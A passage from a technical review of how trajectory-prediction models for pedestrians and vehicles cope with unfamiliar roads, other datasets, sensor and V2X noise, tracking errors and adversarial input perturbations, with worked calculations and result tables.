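| LSTM | 2.09 | 2.26 | 2.09 | 2.11 |
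| WIMP | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| LaneGCN | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| HiVT | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

With ordinary coordinates, the neural models' errors rose by 7% to 12% on unfamiliar layouts, and the nearest-neighbour method's error tripled. The LSTM is the closest of the five to Social LSTM, though it has no pooling. Its error rose by 8%, but because that error was high to begin with, the increase in metres was about twice WIMP's.

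The results with lane-based coordinates suggest that the higher error on the unfamiliar groups wasn't simply due to those roads being harder to predict. With these coordinates, the gap for the neural models shrank to between 0.7% and 1.6%. If the unfamiliar scenes had been harder for other reasons, such as denser traffic, straightening the road shouldn't have had this effect. The change also raised errors on familiar layouts, by at most 1.5% for the neural models and by 31% for the nearest-neighbour method.

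WIMP and LaneGCN were tested on both unfamiliar real roads and the bent roads. Their average error rose by about a tenth or less on the real roads, but in over 60% of scenes a search could find a bend that made them predict a path off the road. Real drivers' tracks contain more clues about what comes next, and a few serious failures can have little effect on an average over 66,000 scenes. The unfamiliar roads also came from the same two cities as the training data, so a third city might contain shapes found in neither the training nor the test roads.

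### From one dataset to another

Testing on a dataset from another city is closer to real deployment, but it changes more than the road layout. Companies label vehicles differently, record at different rates and place their sensors on cars, drones or poles. Drivers' habits and typical speeds also differ. Any of these differences could raise the error even if the roads were identical.

*UniTraj* (Feng, Bahari and colleagues, 2024) brings several vehicle datasets, models and evaluation metrics into one framework. Feng and colleagues found that performance drops significantly when a model is tested on a different dataset from the one it was trained on, and that larger and more varied training data can improve performance substantially. A common format removes differences in how files store the data, but not differences in which vehicles the sensors missed or how the data was labelled.

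Researchers can remove differences in forecast length when they test a model on another dataset. *RetroMotion* (2025) describes a Transformer trained on the Waymo dataset. Its developers set it to predict 6 seconds ahead for tests on Argoverse 2 and 5 seconds ahead for tests on the Chinese dataset V2X-Seq. Otherwise, errors caused by a longer forecast could be mistaken for a failure to generalise. The developers averaged the V2X-Seq results over three parts, recorded from vehicles, from roadside equipment and from both together. Separate results would have been more useful here, since they could show how much the change of sensor matters.

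Differences between datasets also aren't symmetrical. *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings* (2026) converts scenes to short vectors and measures how well one dataset approximates another with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

$P$ describes the dataset to be approximated, and $Q$ describes the dataset used in its place. If bends make up half of the scenes in a city dataset and 5% of those in a highway dataset, the divergence is 0.83 when the highway data stand in for the city data and 0.49 when the city data stand in for the highway data. The first figure is higher because underrepresenting a common type of scene increases the divergence more than overrepresenting a rare one.

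Road shape is only part of the difference. In this paper's tests, models trained on city data did poorly on highways without retraining, even though cities have more varied roads. This may be because few city recordings contain highway speeds. Models moved between highway datasets, including highD and exiD, had low errors on three-second predictions. Both datasets come from drone video of German motorways, so the recording method and driving customs were similar. Highways are also easier to predict, according to the paper.

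*How Does Traffic Environment Quantitatively Affect the Autonomous Driving Prediction?* (2023) proposes a more systematic approach for junctions. It measures how traffic differs between the datasets, then trains a model on each dataset and tests it on the others. This links a rise in error to measured traffic differences rather than just to a change of city, although differences that occur together remain hard to separate.

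The tests therefore differ in how much they reveal about the road itself.

| Test | What else changed besides the road | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bahari and colleagues, bent roads | the speed of some tracks | off-road scenes: 1% to 66% for LaneGCN |
| Ye and colleagues, Argoverse split | possibly traffic and location within the same two cities | error up 7% to 12% for neural models |
| Convolutional social pooling near crashes | traffic, and the city at one site | error up by as much as 14% |
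| Feng and colleagues, separate datasets | drivers, sensors and labels | a significant drop in performance |

The first two rows are the best evidence that layout alone can cause failures. The last two are closer to what a company would encounter in a new city, but they can't show which change caused the failures.

### Adapting to a new place

Adapting a model with recordings from the new location can recover some of the lost accuracy, whatever caused the loss. *Lane-Aware Graph Attention Network for Multi-Vehicle Trajectory Prediction in Expressway Merge Zones* (2026) describes a model that encodes each track with an LSTM and combines neighbours with attention. Trained on NGSIM and tested without adaptation on a merging section of a Chinese expressway, the model had an ADE of 4.12 metres for one-second forecasts and 10.78 metres for three-second ones.

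They then kept the LSTM's weights fixed and retrained the attention layers and the decoder for eight epochs on about 729 vehicles from a different section in the same collection. On the original test section, which was not used in this retraining, the FDE one second ahead fell from 7.08 to 1.43 metres.

Merging behaviour can't explain most of the initial error. Even a car braking at 8 metres per second squared ends up only 4 metres behind its constant-velocity position after one second, so a forecast that repeated the last speed should have been off by less than 7 metres. A mismatch in typical speeds, coordinates or sampling is a more likely cause. NGSIM contains a lot of dense, slow traffic filmed by fixed cameras, and the Chinese recordings come from drones.

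The paper attributes the recovery partly to an LSTM encoder general enough to handle Chinese traffic without retraining. The retrained layers may instead have corrected a simple change of scale. The adapted model's error is also hard to judge without a baseline. On NGSIM, Deo and Trivedi measured an RMSE of 0.73 metres for the constant velocity model one second ahead, about half the adapted model's 1.43 metres. The roads and error measures differ, but retraining on a few hundred local vehicles may have made the network only about as accurate as a constant velocity model, which needs no local data.

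## Tests with sensor noise and tracking errors

The positions that a car or robot gets from a camera, a laser scanner or another vehicle's radio message contain errors, unlike the hand-marked tracks in ETH and UCY. How much these errors harm a prediction depends largely on how much of the observed track the predictor uses.

Suppose every observed position has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres along each axis. The constant velocity model adds the last displacement to the last position twelve times:

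$$\hat{p}_{20} = p_8 + 12(p_8 - p_7) = 13p_8 - 12p_7.$$

This multiplies the error in $p_8$ by 13 and the error in $p_7$ by 12. The final forecast therefore has a standard deviation along each axis of

$$0.1\sqrt{13^2+12^2} = 1.77 \text{ metres}.$$

A straight line through all eight positions does far better:

$$0.1\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{8}+\tfrac{15.5^2}{42}} = 0.24 \text{ metres}.$$

Here, 15.5 is the number of steps from the middle of the observed track to the end of the forecast, and 42 is the sum of the squared distances of the eight observed time steps from their middle. With both axes combined, the forecast endpoint is on average 2.2 metres from the true endpoint when the forecast extends the last displacement, and 0.30 metres when it extends the fitted line.

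Averaging makes predictions less accurate when people change what they are doing. If a pedestrian walks 0.5 metres per step for four steps and then stands still for three, the last displacement correctly predicts that she will stay where she is. The fitted line predicts that she will drift forward and ends 4.0 metres away from her.

A network learns from its training data how much to rely on the latest displacement and how much to average over earlier ones. On clean tracks, the latest displacement is nearly always accurate, so averaging does little to reduce the training error. Schöller and colleagues found that the latest displacement influenced their networks' forecasts by far the most. Yu and Zhou (2021), in *Towards Robust Human Trajectory Prediction in Raw Videos*, also call it the dominant predictor and warn that small position errors can therefore change a forecast considerably. Social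 LSTM reads all eight positions and could learn to average over them, but training on hand-marked tracks doesn't teach it to.

The calculation also depends on how strongly successive errors are correlated. The table gives the standard deviation of the final forecast along each axis, in metres, for different levels of correlation, with the error at every position still 0.1 metres.

| Errors in the observed track | Repeating the last displacement | Line through eight positions |
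|---|---|---|
| Independent at every step | 1.77 | 0.24 |
| Correlation of 0.85 between successive steps | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| The same at every step | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A constant position error of 0.1 metres shifts the whole track without changing its displacements, so the forecast is off by the same 0.1 metres. If real errors last for several frames, tests that draw a new error for every frame therefore exaggerate the harm to a predictor that relies on the latest displacement.

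### Neighbours in the wrong grid cell

In Social LSTM, position errors also affect the social pooling. If the grid cells are 1 metre wide and a neighbour is 0.95 metres to the right of the person at the centre, an error of 0.1 metres to the right moves her into the next cell. All 128 numbers of her hidden state move with her, so different weights apply to them.

If the errors in both people's positions have a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per axis, the error in the offset between them has a standard deviation of 0.14 metres per axis and an average size of 0.11 metres. This average is 19% of a cell's width in the TrajNet++ version, whose cells are 0.6 metres wide. If neighbours are equally likely to be anywhere in a cell, each also has a 19% chance of crossing a border along one axis, and a 34% chance of being put in the wrong cell when both axes are counted. With five neighbours, an average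 of 1.7 are in the wrong cell at each step. Cells 1 metre wide lower the chance of a wrong cell to 21%, but they mix more hidden states together.

Directional pooling has an additional problem because it fills the cells with relative velocities. The same position errors give each component of a relative velocity an error of 0.5 metres per second. Two friends walking side by side would seem to be moving apart or towards each other at close to half walking speed. The original social pooling uses hidden states, which could smooth out some of this error because they combine several steps. This may be an advantage that doesn't show up in tests on clean tracks.

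Errors that affect everyone equally disrupt social pooling much less. If a shaking camera shifts all the tracks by 0.3 metres in the same direction, the offsets between people stay the same, so every neighbour remains in the right cell of the pooling grid.

### LSTM predictors with noisy input

In *Deep learning for location prediction on noisy trajectories* (2023), Kandhare and colleagues tested an LSTM with zero-mean Gaussian noise added to the positions. The noise had a standard deviation of up to 0.5 metres, and the LSTM's accuracy fell substantially. They also proposed an LSTM that uses polar coordinates to cope better with such noise. This account relies on the summary by Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues in *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise* (2026), which gives no error figures, so it supports the claim that accuracy fell but not by how much.

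Muñoz Sánchez, Silvas and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Benchmark of Road User Trajectory Prediction Models for Automated Driving*, report exact results for another kind of error, a wrong heading. They had tried predictors in a real vehicle and seen larger heading errors than they expected. Many predictors first shift the scene to put the agent at the origin, then rotate it so that the agent faces a fixed direction, so a wrong heading rotates the entire scene by the wrong angle. As an extreme case, they added 90 degrees to the last observed heading.

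Their LSTM has an encoder and a decoder with three layers of 128 units each, and it uses neither neighbours nor a map. They compared it with the constant velocity model and two predictors that use both, MotionCNN, which reads the scene as an image, and MultiPath++. Each model predicted 8 seconds of movement from 1 second of observation, at ten frames per second, for about 64,000 road users in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. In a second test, the researchers deleted every observation except the most recent one, as happens when a sensor has just detected a road user. The table gives the minADE in metres.

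| Model | Original data | Heading off by 90° | Same, after retraining | One observation | Same, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 8.83 | 8.83 | – | 8.83 | – |
| LSTM | 5.16 | 23.45 | 6.30 | 9.44 | 9.37 |
| MotionCNN | 1.39 | 18.74 | 1.46 | 3.96 | 1.75 |
| MultiPath++ | 1.34 | 20.70 | 1.31 | 2.49 | 2.40 |

The heading error multiplied the LSTM's error by 4.5 and made all three networks much worse than the constant velocity model, which doesn't use the heading. Retraining on the original data plus a copy with the same kind of error removed most of the damage. But every altered case had the same 90-degree offset. A network could learn to recognise that offset by comparing the heading with the direction of velocity, and the test doesn't show how it would deal with an error of 30 degrees.

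Errors in estimated heading don't directly affect Social LSTM, which has no heading input and doesn't rotate the scene. They would affect a version that rotated every track to face the same way so that it didn't learn the usual direction of travel. If someone walks 0.5 metres per step and the position errors are 0.1 metres per axis, their direction appears to vary randomly by about 16 degrees. Schöller and colleagues rotated the training tracks by random angles, which avoids this risk because it requires no heading estimate.

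The single-observation test is more relevant to Social LSTM, which also has to handle people who have just come into view. The LSTM did worse than the constant velocity model in this test, and retraining barely helped. Its input for the remaining frame included the agent's velocity, so repeating that velocity would have given a lower error. The comparison favours the constant velocity model, though, because the dataset supplies a velocity even for a single frame, and a camera can't measure velocity from one sighting.

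### Five Transformers with sensing and localisation noise

Salehi and colleagues tested five Transformer predictors on Argoverse 2: DeMo, DeMo++, QCNet, SIMPL and Forecast-MAE. All five use a map, and their developers had trained them on clean tracks. Argoverse 2 includes objects up to 250 metres from the recording vehicle, because the dataset's makers combined the observations of several vehicles and corrected them afterwards. A single car on the road receives information about distant or hidden objects only if another vehicle or a roadside unit sends it by radio, through vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication.

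The researchers therefore used two noise models:

- Sensing noise affects objects that the car's own sensors detect. Its standard deviation is 0.001 times the distance, so at 50 metres it is 0.05 metres for position, 0.05 metres per second for speed and 0.05 radians, or 2.9 degrees, for heading.
- V2X noise affects the positions of objects that the car knows about only by radio. It represents the reporting vehicle's uncertainty about its own location, with a standard deviation of up to 2 metres in the main test and 5 metres in a harder one.

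The car always detects a visible object within 90 metres and never detects one beyond 140 metres. Between those distances, the probability of detection falls steadily, reaching 50% at 115 metres. The car can't detect an object hidden behind another at any distance.

The next table shows the results for DeMo++. The miss rate is the share of cases in which all six forecasts end more than 2 metres from the true endpoint. The last column scores only the forecast with the highest confidence.

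| Noise | minADE, six forecasts (m) | minFDE, six forecasts (m) | Miss rate | ADE, top forecast (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 1.12 | 12% | 1.50 |
| Sensing noise only | 0.86 | 1.39 | 16% | 1.77 |
| With V2X noise of 0.5 m | 1.33 | 1.88 | 23% | 2.64 |
| With V2X noise of 1 m | 1.82 | 2.52 | 28% | 3.54 |
| With V2X noise of 2 m | 2.46 | 3.40 | 33% | 4.79 |

With V2X noise of 2 metres, the minADE was four times its original value. Some plotted forecasts left the road, and the forecast with the highest confidence was no longer the most accurate. The other four models also got much worse, and errors across all five rose by a factor of up to six. Forecast-MAE had the largest distance errors. SIMPL's minFDE reached about 5 metres, while DeMo++ and QCNet stayed below 4 metres.

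### Are the models robust to sensing noise?

In tests by Salehi and colleagues, sensing noise alone raised DeMo++'s minADE by 41%, its minFDE by 24% and its miss rate by a third. These increases make it hard to accept the paper's description of all five models as relatively robust to sensing noise. By comparison, the neural models that Ye and colleagues tested on unfamiliar road layouts had errors only 7% to 12% higher.

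The position noise never exceeds a standard deviation of 0.14 metres, yet the minADE rose by 0.25 metres, which is a large increase for such a small disturbance. Increasing the V2X noise from 0 to 2 metres added another 1.60 metres, which is less than the noise itself. The models are robust to sensing noise only in comparison with V2X noise, which increases the error much more.

Heading errors may explain part of the increase. If a car travels at 10 metres per second and a predictor relies on a heading that is wrong by 2.9 degrees, the forecast will be off by 3 metres to the side after six seconds. Salehi and colleagues changed position, speed and heading together, so their results don't show how much each contributed. Their separate effects matter for Social LSTM because errors in the speed and heading data wouldn't affect it, but it still has to infer both from noisy positions.

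A similar problem affects their conclusion about objects that the car's sensors could see for more than 90% of the observed track. With V2X noise of 2 metres, the minADE for these objects was 52% higher than on clean data, which the researchers attribute to the few frames in which the objects were known only by radio. But sensing noise alone raised the average minADE over all objects by 41%, so it could account for much of the increase.

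### Fresh errors or lasting ones

Salehi and colleagues apply the sensing noise at each time step, which implies a new error every 0.1 seconds. They don't state whether they also redrew the V2X error for each frame or kept one offset for each object. If they redrew it, a car travelling at 10 metres per second with V2X noise of 2 metres would appear to move backwards in about 36% of frames. Real positioning errors rarely change this much from frame to frame. When a satellite signal reflects off a building, the error stays similar for several seconds, so the reported position tends to be off in the same direction.

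The results suggest that the errors changed from frame to frame. If they had stayed constant, 5 metres of V2X noise would have shifted an object's track by 6.3 metres on average, and the track alone would contain no sign of the shift. A map could reveal a shift that put a car beside the road, but not a 6-metre shift along its lane. Yet after retraining on noisy tracks, DeMo++ had a minFDE of only about 1.5 metres at this noise level. This is not proof, because objects that the car's own sensors detected throughout had no V2X error, which lowers the average.

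If the test drew a new error independently for each frame, it probably exaggerates the damage to a predictor that relies on recent displacements. It would also exaggerate the benefit of retraining, because a network can learn to average out jitter but not a constant offset. Real V2X errors are also shared across objects. A vehicle that misjudges its own position shifts every object it reports in the same way, which preserves the distances between those objects but not their distances from objects that the receiving car detects with its own sensors.

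### Filtering the input or retraining the model

One remedy is to clean the track before passing it to the predictor, for example with a Kalman filter. The filter predicts the next position from the current speed, then compares the prediction with the new measurement and estimates a point between the two. The lower the measurement noise assumed in the filter, the closer the estimate is to the measurement.

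The alternative is to add noise to the training tracks and leave the true futures unchanged, so the network learns how much weight to give each position. Salehi and colleagues tried both remedies on DeMo++ and Forecast-MAE. For retraining, they added sensing noise and V2X noise of 0.1 to 2 metres. The minFDE values below are for 5 metres of V2X noise, well beyond the training range.

| Model | With a Kalman filter (m) | Retrained on noisy tracks (m) |
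|---|---|---|
| DeMo++ | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Forecast-MAE | 9.8 | 1.8 |

At noise levels within the training range, the retrained models' errors stayed below about 1.2 times their values on clean inputs. With the filter, errors reached about 2.5 times the clean-input values for DeMo++ and four times for Forecast-MAE.

Retraining clearly outperformed the filter, but the filter's settings were wrong for heavy noise. Salehi and colleagues used one set of values for every noise level, which assumed position errors of 0.3 metres. If the filter's own prediction is also uncertain by 0.3 metres, the filter moves its estimate halfway towards each measurement. When the measurement error is actually 2 metres, the best choice is to move only 2% of the way. A practical filter could use different settings for objects the car detects itself and objects reported only by radio, since the car can distinguish them.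 The comparison therefore shows that retraining beats one fixed filter, and a better filter might reduce the gap.

Retraining can also reduce accuracy on clean tracks. *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (2024), which covers 17 papers, finds that altering inputs in training and testing is the most common approach and that performance in ordinary situations tends to fall after such training. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues found that retraining with heading errors raised the LSTM's error on the original data by 4.5% but lowered that of MultiPath++ by 0.8%. Retraining without road information raised the error of MultiPath++ by 16%, the largest increase in their study. Salehi and colleagues included sensing noise in every test of the retrained models, so any loss of accuracy on perfectly clean tracks remains unknown.

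A different architecture might also help. *MacFormer* (2023) introduces a Transformer that links road and vehicle information more closely, and compares it with LaneGCN and MultiPath++ on Argoverse 1 tracks with missing frames or random noise. The paper reports that its model lost the least accuracy.

### What a tracker gets wrong

Added noise leaves every person with one complete track. A real system has to build the tracks itself. A detector finds the people in each frame, and a tracker decides which detections belong to the same person. This can fail in several ways:

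- The detector misses someone who is behind a tree or another person.
- The detector reports a person who isn't there, which creates a false track.
- The tracker loses someone and gives them a new identity later, which breaks one track into two.
- The tracker swaps the identities of two people who pass close to each other.

A missed detection changes a pedestrian's apparent speed if the program ignores the gap. A pedestrian who walks 0.5 metres per 0.4-second step and disappears for two frames is 1.5 metres from her last detected position when she reappears. If the network treats the detections before and after the gap as consecutive, she seems to have walked at 3.75 metres per second instead of 1.25. A broken track causes the same difficulty as a late detection, because the new identity starts without a history.

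A long history becomes a disadvantage when the tracker swaps two people's identities. Suppose Ann walks to the right and Ben to the left, both at 0.5 metres per step, on lines 0.6 metres apart. They pass halfway through the observed track, and the tracker moves Ann's label to Ben. The eight positions under that label now go right for the first half and left for the second. Repeating the last displacement predicts Ben's path perfectly, while a line fitted through all eight positions ends 6.9 metres away from him. However, the label jumps 0.6 metres sideways in the frame where the swap happens, and a forecast that repeats this jump ends 9.4 metres from Ben.

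No fixed amount of averaging suits both jitter and identity swaps. An LSTM's gates could in principle learn to discard the stored history after a swap makes the track jump, but only if the training data contains such jumps, and hand-marked tracks rarely contain them.

### Repairing tracks with the forecasts

Yu and Zhou studied these failures with an LSTM encoder and decoder trained on correct tracks. They ran a detector and SORT, a widely used tracker based on a Kalman filter, on test videos from the Stanford Drone Dataset and gave the resulting tracks to the network. They report that forecasts from these tracks were significantly less accurate than forecasts from hand-marked ones, especially with small figures, crowds or camera movement.

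Their remedy uses the forecasts to repair the tracks. It first smooths the displacements:

$$\Delta'_t = \alpha\Delta_t + (1-\alpha)(\Delta'_{t-1}+b_{t-1}).$$

$\Delta_t$ is the latest measured displacement, $\Delta'_t$ is its smoothed version, $b$ is the recent trend in the smoothed values, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. If a pedestrian has been walking steadily at 0.5 metres per step and a position error makes the latest step look like 0.7 metres, the smoothed value is 0.6. Over a 12-step forecast, smoothing cuts the error in distance walked from 2.4 to 1.2 metres.

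The program makes a forecast from every detection and links detections whose forecasts match. Two detections of the same person close together in time should lead to nearly the same future path, even if the detector missed her in between. When two people pass each other, their positions are close but their forecasts point in opposite directions, which helps the program tell them apart. On the drone videos, the method reduced identity swaps by more than 65%.

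Forecast error is difficult to measure in this setting because Yu and Zhou can calculate an ADE only for people whom the tracker found and followed closely enough to match with a true track. If a tracker loses the hardest tenth of the pedestrians, their forecasts drop out of the average and the ADE may improve. Yu and Zhou therefore plot the ADE against the share of people matched, so that a method can't look better simply by leaving out difficult cases.

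### Training on tracker output

A network can also be trained on tracks that contain the tracker's errors. In *RobustTP*, Chandra, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) trained a network that combines LSTMs with convolutional layers, using tracks extracted automatically from video of dense mixed traffic. It predicts the next 5 seconds from 3 seconds of observation. They report an ADE up to 18% lower and an FDE up to 35.5% lower than the next best method, among methods that included Social GAN and convolutional social pooling. The methods also differ in architecture, so these figures don't isolate the benefit of training on noisy tracks.

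*Peeking into the Future* (2019) likewise trains a predictor of pedestrians' paths and activities on the output of a detector and tracker. Its evaluation assumes that each track starts close to the person's true position, so it leaves out false tracks and people the detector finds late.

### Telling the predictor which positions to trust

A tracker often has some indication that a position is unreliable, such as a low confidence score or two detections that fit the same person. Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, pass this information to the predictor. They replace each observed position with a bivariate Gaussian, described by the same five numbers that Social LSTM uses for its output. Its covariance, which describes the spread along both axes and the correlation between them, is

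$$\Sigma = \sum_k w_k\Sigma_k + \sum_k w_k(\mu_k-\mu)(\mu_k-\mu)^T, \qquad \mu = \sum_k w_k\mu_k.$$

Each $k$ is a detection that might belong to the person, with position $\mu_k$, uncertainty $\Sigma_k$, and weight $w_k$ from the tracker's matching scores. The first sum covers uncertainty about where each detection is, and the second covers uncertainty about which detection belongs to the person.

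Suppose two detections are 1 metre apart along the x axis, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Their weighted mean is 0.3 metres from the first, and their spread around it contributes a variance of $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$ square metres. The researchers set the variance of each detection to the squared width of its box divided by its confidence. If both boxes are 0.5 metres wide with a confidence of 0.8, this adds about 0.31 square metres. The total is 0.52 square metres, or a standard deviation of 0.72 metres. Giving this variance to the predictor marks the position as uncertain, but the mean still lies between the two detections, where there may be nobody.

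The variance of a detection is only a rough signal. Even a detection with full confidence gets a standard deviation as large as its box, and Da Silva Martins and colleagues say this isn't a calibrated estimate.

Three recent pedestrian predictors, VISTA, MART and SingularTrajectory, were each trained in five ways and tested on the output of the BoT-SORT tracker. All versions received the uncertainty of each position and were trained to minimize negative log-likelihood. The table gives the best-of-20 ADE in metres on two sets of surveillance video, Oxford Town Centre first and VIRAT second.

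| Training or filtering | VISTA | MART | SingularTrajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean tracks | 1.57 / 0.76 | 0.81 / 1.09 | 0.91 / 0.90 |
| Clean tracks, Kalman filter in testing | 0.69 / 0.58 | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.76 / 0.72 |
| Output of the same tracker | 0.91 / 0.85 | 0.68 / 0.69 | 0.72 / 0.61 |
| Clean tracks with added noise | 0.64 / 0.58 | 0.58 / 0.55 | 0.60 / 0.51 |
| Added noise and a teacher network | 0.56 / 0.52 | 0.51 / 0.43 | 0.54 / 0.43 |

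Training with added noise matched or beat the Kalman filter in every column. This result, obtained with real tracker output, supports the conclusion of Salehi and colleagues. Added noise also beat training on the tracker's own output, which is surprising because that output should most closely resemble the test data. Da Silva Martins and colleagues suggest that a network can learn the quirks of one tracker too closely. Added noise may also make the training data more varied, because a program can generate new errors for the same track many times.

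The last row uses distillation. A teacher network learns from clean tracks, and a student network that sees only noisy ones learns to copy the teacher's predicted positions but not its confidence. When the researchers trained the student to copy both on VIRAT, the errors were 0.58, 0.56 and 0.52 metres, no better than with added noise alone. The teacher's confidence comes from its clean input, which the student doesn't have.

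The study also includes a comparison with NATRA, which trains a network to ignore the noise in a track. On Oxford Town Centre, NATRA's ADE was 0.66 metres with VISTA, 0.63 with MART and 0.65 with SingularTrajectory, each slightly worse than with plain added noise. Da Silva Martins and colleagues had to rebuild NATRA from its published description because its code isn't public, so the original might do better.

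### How added noise differs from tracking error

Da Silva Martins and colleagues made their noise more realistic by letting each error carry over to the next step. They used an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which an error drifts at random but is constantly drawn back towards zero:

$$n_{t+1} = n_t - \theta n_t\,\Delta t + \sigma\sqrt{\Delta t}\;\xi_t.$$

Here $n_t$ is the error at step $t$, $\xi_t$ is a new random number for each axis, $\sigma$ sets the size of the random changes, and $\theta$ is 0.15. If $\Delta t$ is 1, each error includes 85% of the previous one. The researchers took the range of noise levels from the errors of a real tracker on the training videos.

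They compared this with noise drawn independently at each step, again on Oxford Town Centre. Training with persistent rather than independent noise lowered the ADE on these real tracks from 0.92 to 0.64 metres for VISTA and from 0.70 to 0.60 for SingularTrajectory, but only from 0.60 to 0.58 for MART. Independent noise still helped all three models compared with no noise.

Even persistent noise leaves out many tracking errors. Da Silva Martins and colleagues exclude missing observations and completed identity swaps from their method. The errors they add also don't depend on the scene, whereas a real tracker fails most often when people block each other from view or pass close together. These are the moments when pedestrians are most likely to react to someone, and when Social LSTM's predictions depend most on accurate positions for nearby people.

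The first 80% of each video was used for training and the rest for testing, so both had the same cameras, noise levels, layout and crowd habits. In a new place, a lower camera or a denser crowd could change how often the tracker fails, and the noise the model learned in training might no longer match.

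## Tests with the worst small change to the input

Noise tests measure how typical errors affect a predictor's accuracy. Another kind of test searches for the most harmful change of a given size. For a crowd predictor, this kind of test looks for the smallest change to one person's observed path that makes the model predict she will walk into someone.

In *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?*, Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues (2021) ran this test on Social LSTM and five later models. Researchers call the search for the worst small change an adversarial attack, and the change it finds an adversarial perturbation.

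The researchers looked for predicted collisions because people rarely walk into each other, so a predicted collision is almost certainly wrong whatever the observed path. A distance error would be hard to interpret because nobody knows where a person would have gone after a slightly different start.

### How the search works

The program shifts the observed positions of one person and leaves the neighbours' tracks as recorded. It succeeds if it finds shifts $r_s$ such that

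$$\lVert r_s\rVert \le 0.2 \text{ m at every observed step } s, \qquad \lVert \hat{Y}_t^{\,j} - \hat{Y}_t^{\,1}\rVert < 0.2 \text{ m for some } j \text{ and } t.$$

$\hat{Y}_t^{\,1}$ is the shifted person's predicted position at step $t$, and $\hat{Y}_t^{\,j}$ is neighbour $j$'s. A collision counts only if two people's centres are less than 0.2 metres apart, where their bodies would clearly overlap.

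The search keeps the trained weights fixed and uses back-propagation to find how each observed coordinate affects the distance between the predicted paths. It then shifts the coordinates slightly to bring the paths closer together, cuts back any shift beyond the limit, and repeats these steps up to 100 times, stopping at the first collision. The published pseudo-code applies the limit to x and y separately, so a position might move up to 0.28 metres diagonally.

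### Results for six models

The table gives the share of test cases in which the person's predicted path collides with a neighbour's. The last column is the average shift per observed position.

| Model | Collisions, original | Collisions, attacked | Average shift (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social LSTM | 7.8% | 89.8% | 0.031 |
| Social Attention | 9.4% | 86.4% | 0.057 |
| Social GAN | 13.9% | 85.0% | 0.034 |
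| Directional pooling | 7.3% | 88.0% | 0.042 |
| Social-STGCNN | 16.3% | 59.1% | 0.11 |
| PECNet | 15.0% | 64.9% | 0.071 |

Social LSTM had the highest collision rate under attack, and attacking it took the smallest average shift in the input. The first four models used the same TrajNet++ data, with nine observed positions. Social-STGCNN, which relates people through a graph, and PECNet, which predicts endpoints first, used other data, so their lower rates don't prove that their designs are safer.

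An average shift of 3 centimetres can include much larger shifts at individual positions. Over nine positions it adds up to 0.28 metres, which could all fall on the last two positions, with 0.14 metres at each. If those two shifts point in opposite directions, a forecast that repeats the last displacement ends 3.5 metres from where it would have ended. Social LSTM may not follow that rule, but the example shows that even a very simple predictor can turn a small shift in its input into a large one in its forecast. Saadatnejad and colleagues didn't attack this constant velocity model. Doing so would have helped to separate this effect from weaknesses specific to neural networks.

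### Aimed changes and random ones

Most further experiments used directional pooling, which had the lowest original collision rate. The next table compares random noise with three versions of the search that choose a target in different ways.

| Change to the observed track | Collisions | Average shift (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 17.6% | 0.199 |
| Search that reduces all distances at once | 44.7% | 0.179 |
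| Search aimed at the closest neighbour and time step | 84.8% | 0.041 |
| Search that learns where to aim | 88.0% | 0.042 |

Random noise was nearly five times as large as the best search's shifts, yet it caused far fewer collisions. A collision requires two predicted paths to come within 0.2 metres of each other at the same moment, and random shifts rarely cause that, though they may have moved the forecasts a long way. The first search also did poorly, probably because it targeted every neighbour at every step, including people too far away to reach.

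The 88.0% is the share of scenes in which the search found at least one harmful change, not the share of small changes that cause harm. If exactly one in a million allowed changes in every scene caused a predicted collision, a perfect search would find one in 100% of scenes, but an allowed change picked uniformly at random would cause a predicted collision only once in a million cases. Estimating how often the model fails on the road would require data on how often each kind of error occurs there and, for deliberate attacks, how often someone attempts one.

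A worst case can still disprove a general claim. If shifting a track by a few centimetres makes a model predict a collision, the model hasn't learned to avoid collisions reliably, even if that shift almost never occurs.

### Changes that carry over to other models

Saadatnejad and colleagues also applied the changes they had found for one model to other models. Each column of the table is for the model they used to find the changes, and each row gives the collision rates of the model they then tested on the changed tracks.

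| Model tested | Social LSTM | Social Attention | Social GAN | Directional pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social LSTM | 89.8% | 82.7% | 85.1% | 68.3% |
| Social Attention | 53.0% | 86.4% | 57.8% | 70.0% |
| Social GAN | 40.8% | 59.7% | 85.0% | 84.1% |
| Directional pooling | 88.4% | 81.3% | 55.6% | 88.0% |
| Social force | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 0.6% |

The neural models therefore share weaknesses. Saadatnejad and colleagues suggest this may be because none of the models has a built-in rule against collisions and the small training sets leave many situations unexplored. The table also shows that the search doesn't always find the worst change. Directional pooling collided slightly more often with changes made for Social LSTM than with those made for itself, so the rates are lower bounds on what a better search could achieve.

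The hand-written social force model had no collisions before the attack and a collision rate near 1% during it, because a repulsive force keeps its simulated walkers apart. But the researchers never searched for input changes that would make this particular model fail, so the comparison favours it. It was also much less accurate than social pooling in Kothari and colleagues' tests on real recordings.

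### Why the forecasts change so much

To find out which part of the track matters most, Saadatnejad and colleagues added random noise of less than 0.2 metres to one observed position at a time. The forecasts changed most when the last position was noisy. The input changes found by the search were also larger towards the end of the track. This agrees with Schöller and colleagues' finding that the latest displacement dominates a network's forecast.

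A second experiment tested whether the models react to other people. The search looked for a harmful change to a person's track while treating the neighbours' predicted paths as fixed. In the published example, the change it found caused no collision, although the ordinary search had succeeded on the same scene. The neighbours' predicted paths probably moved aside when the person's track changed. The ordinary search succeeds because it accounts for these reactions.

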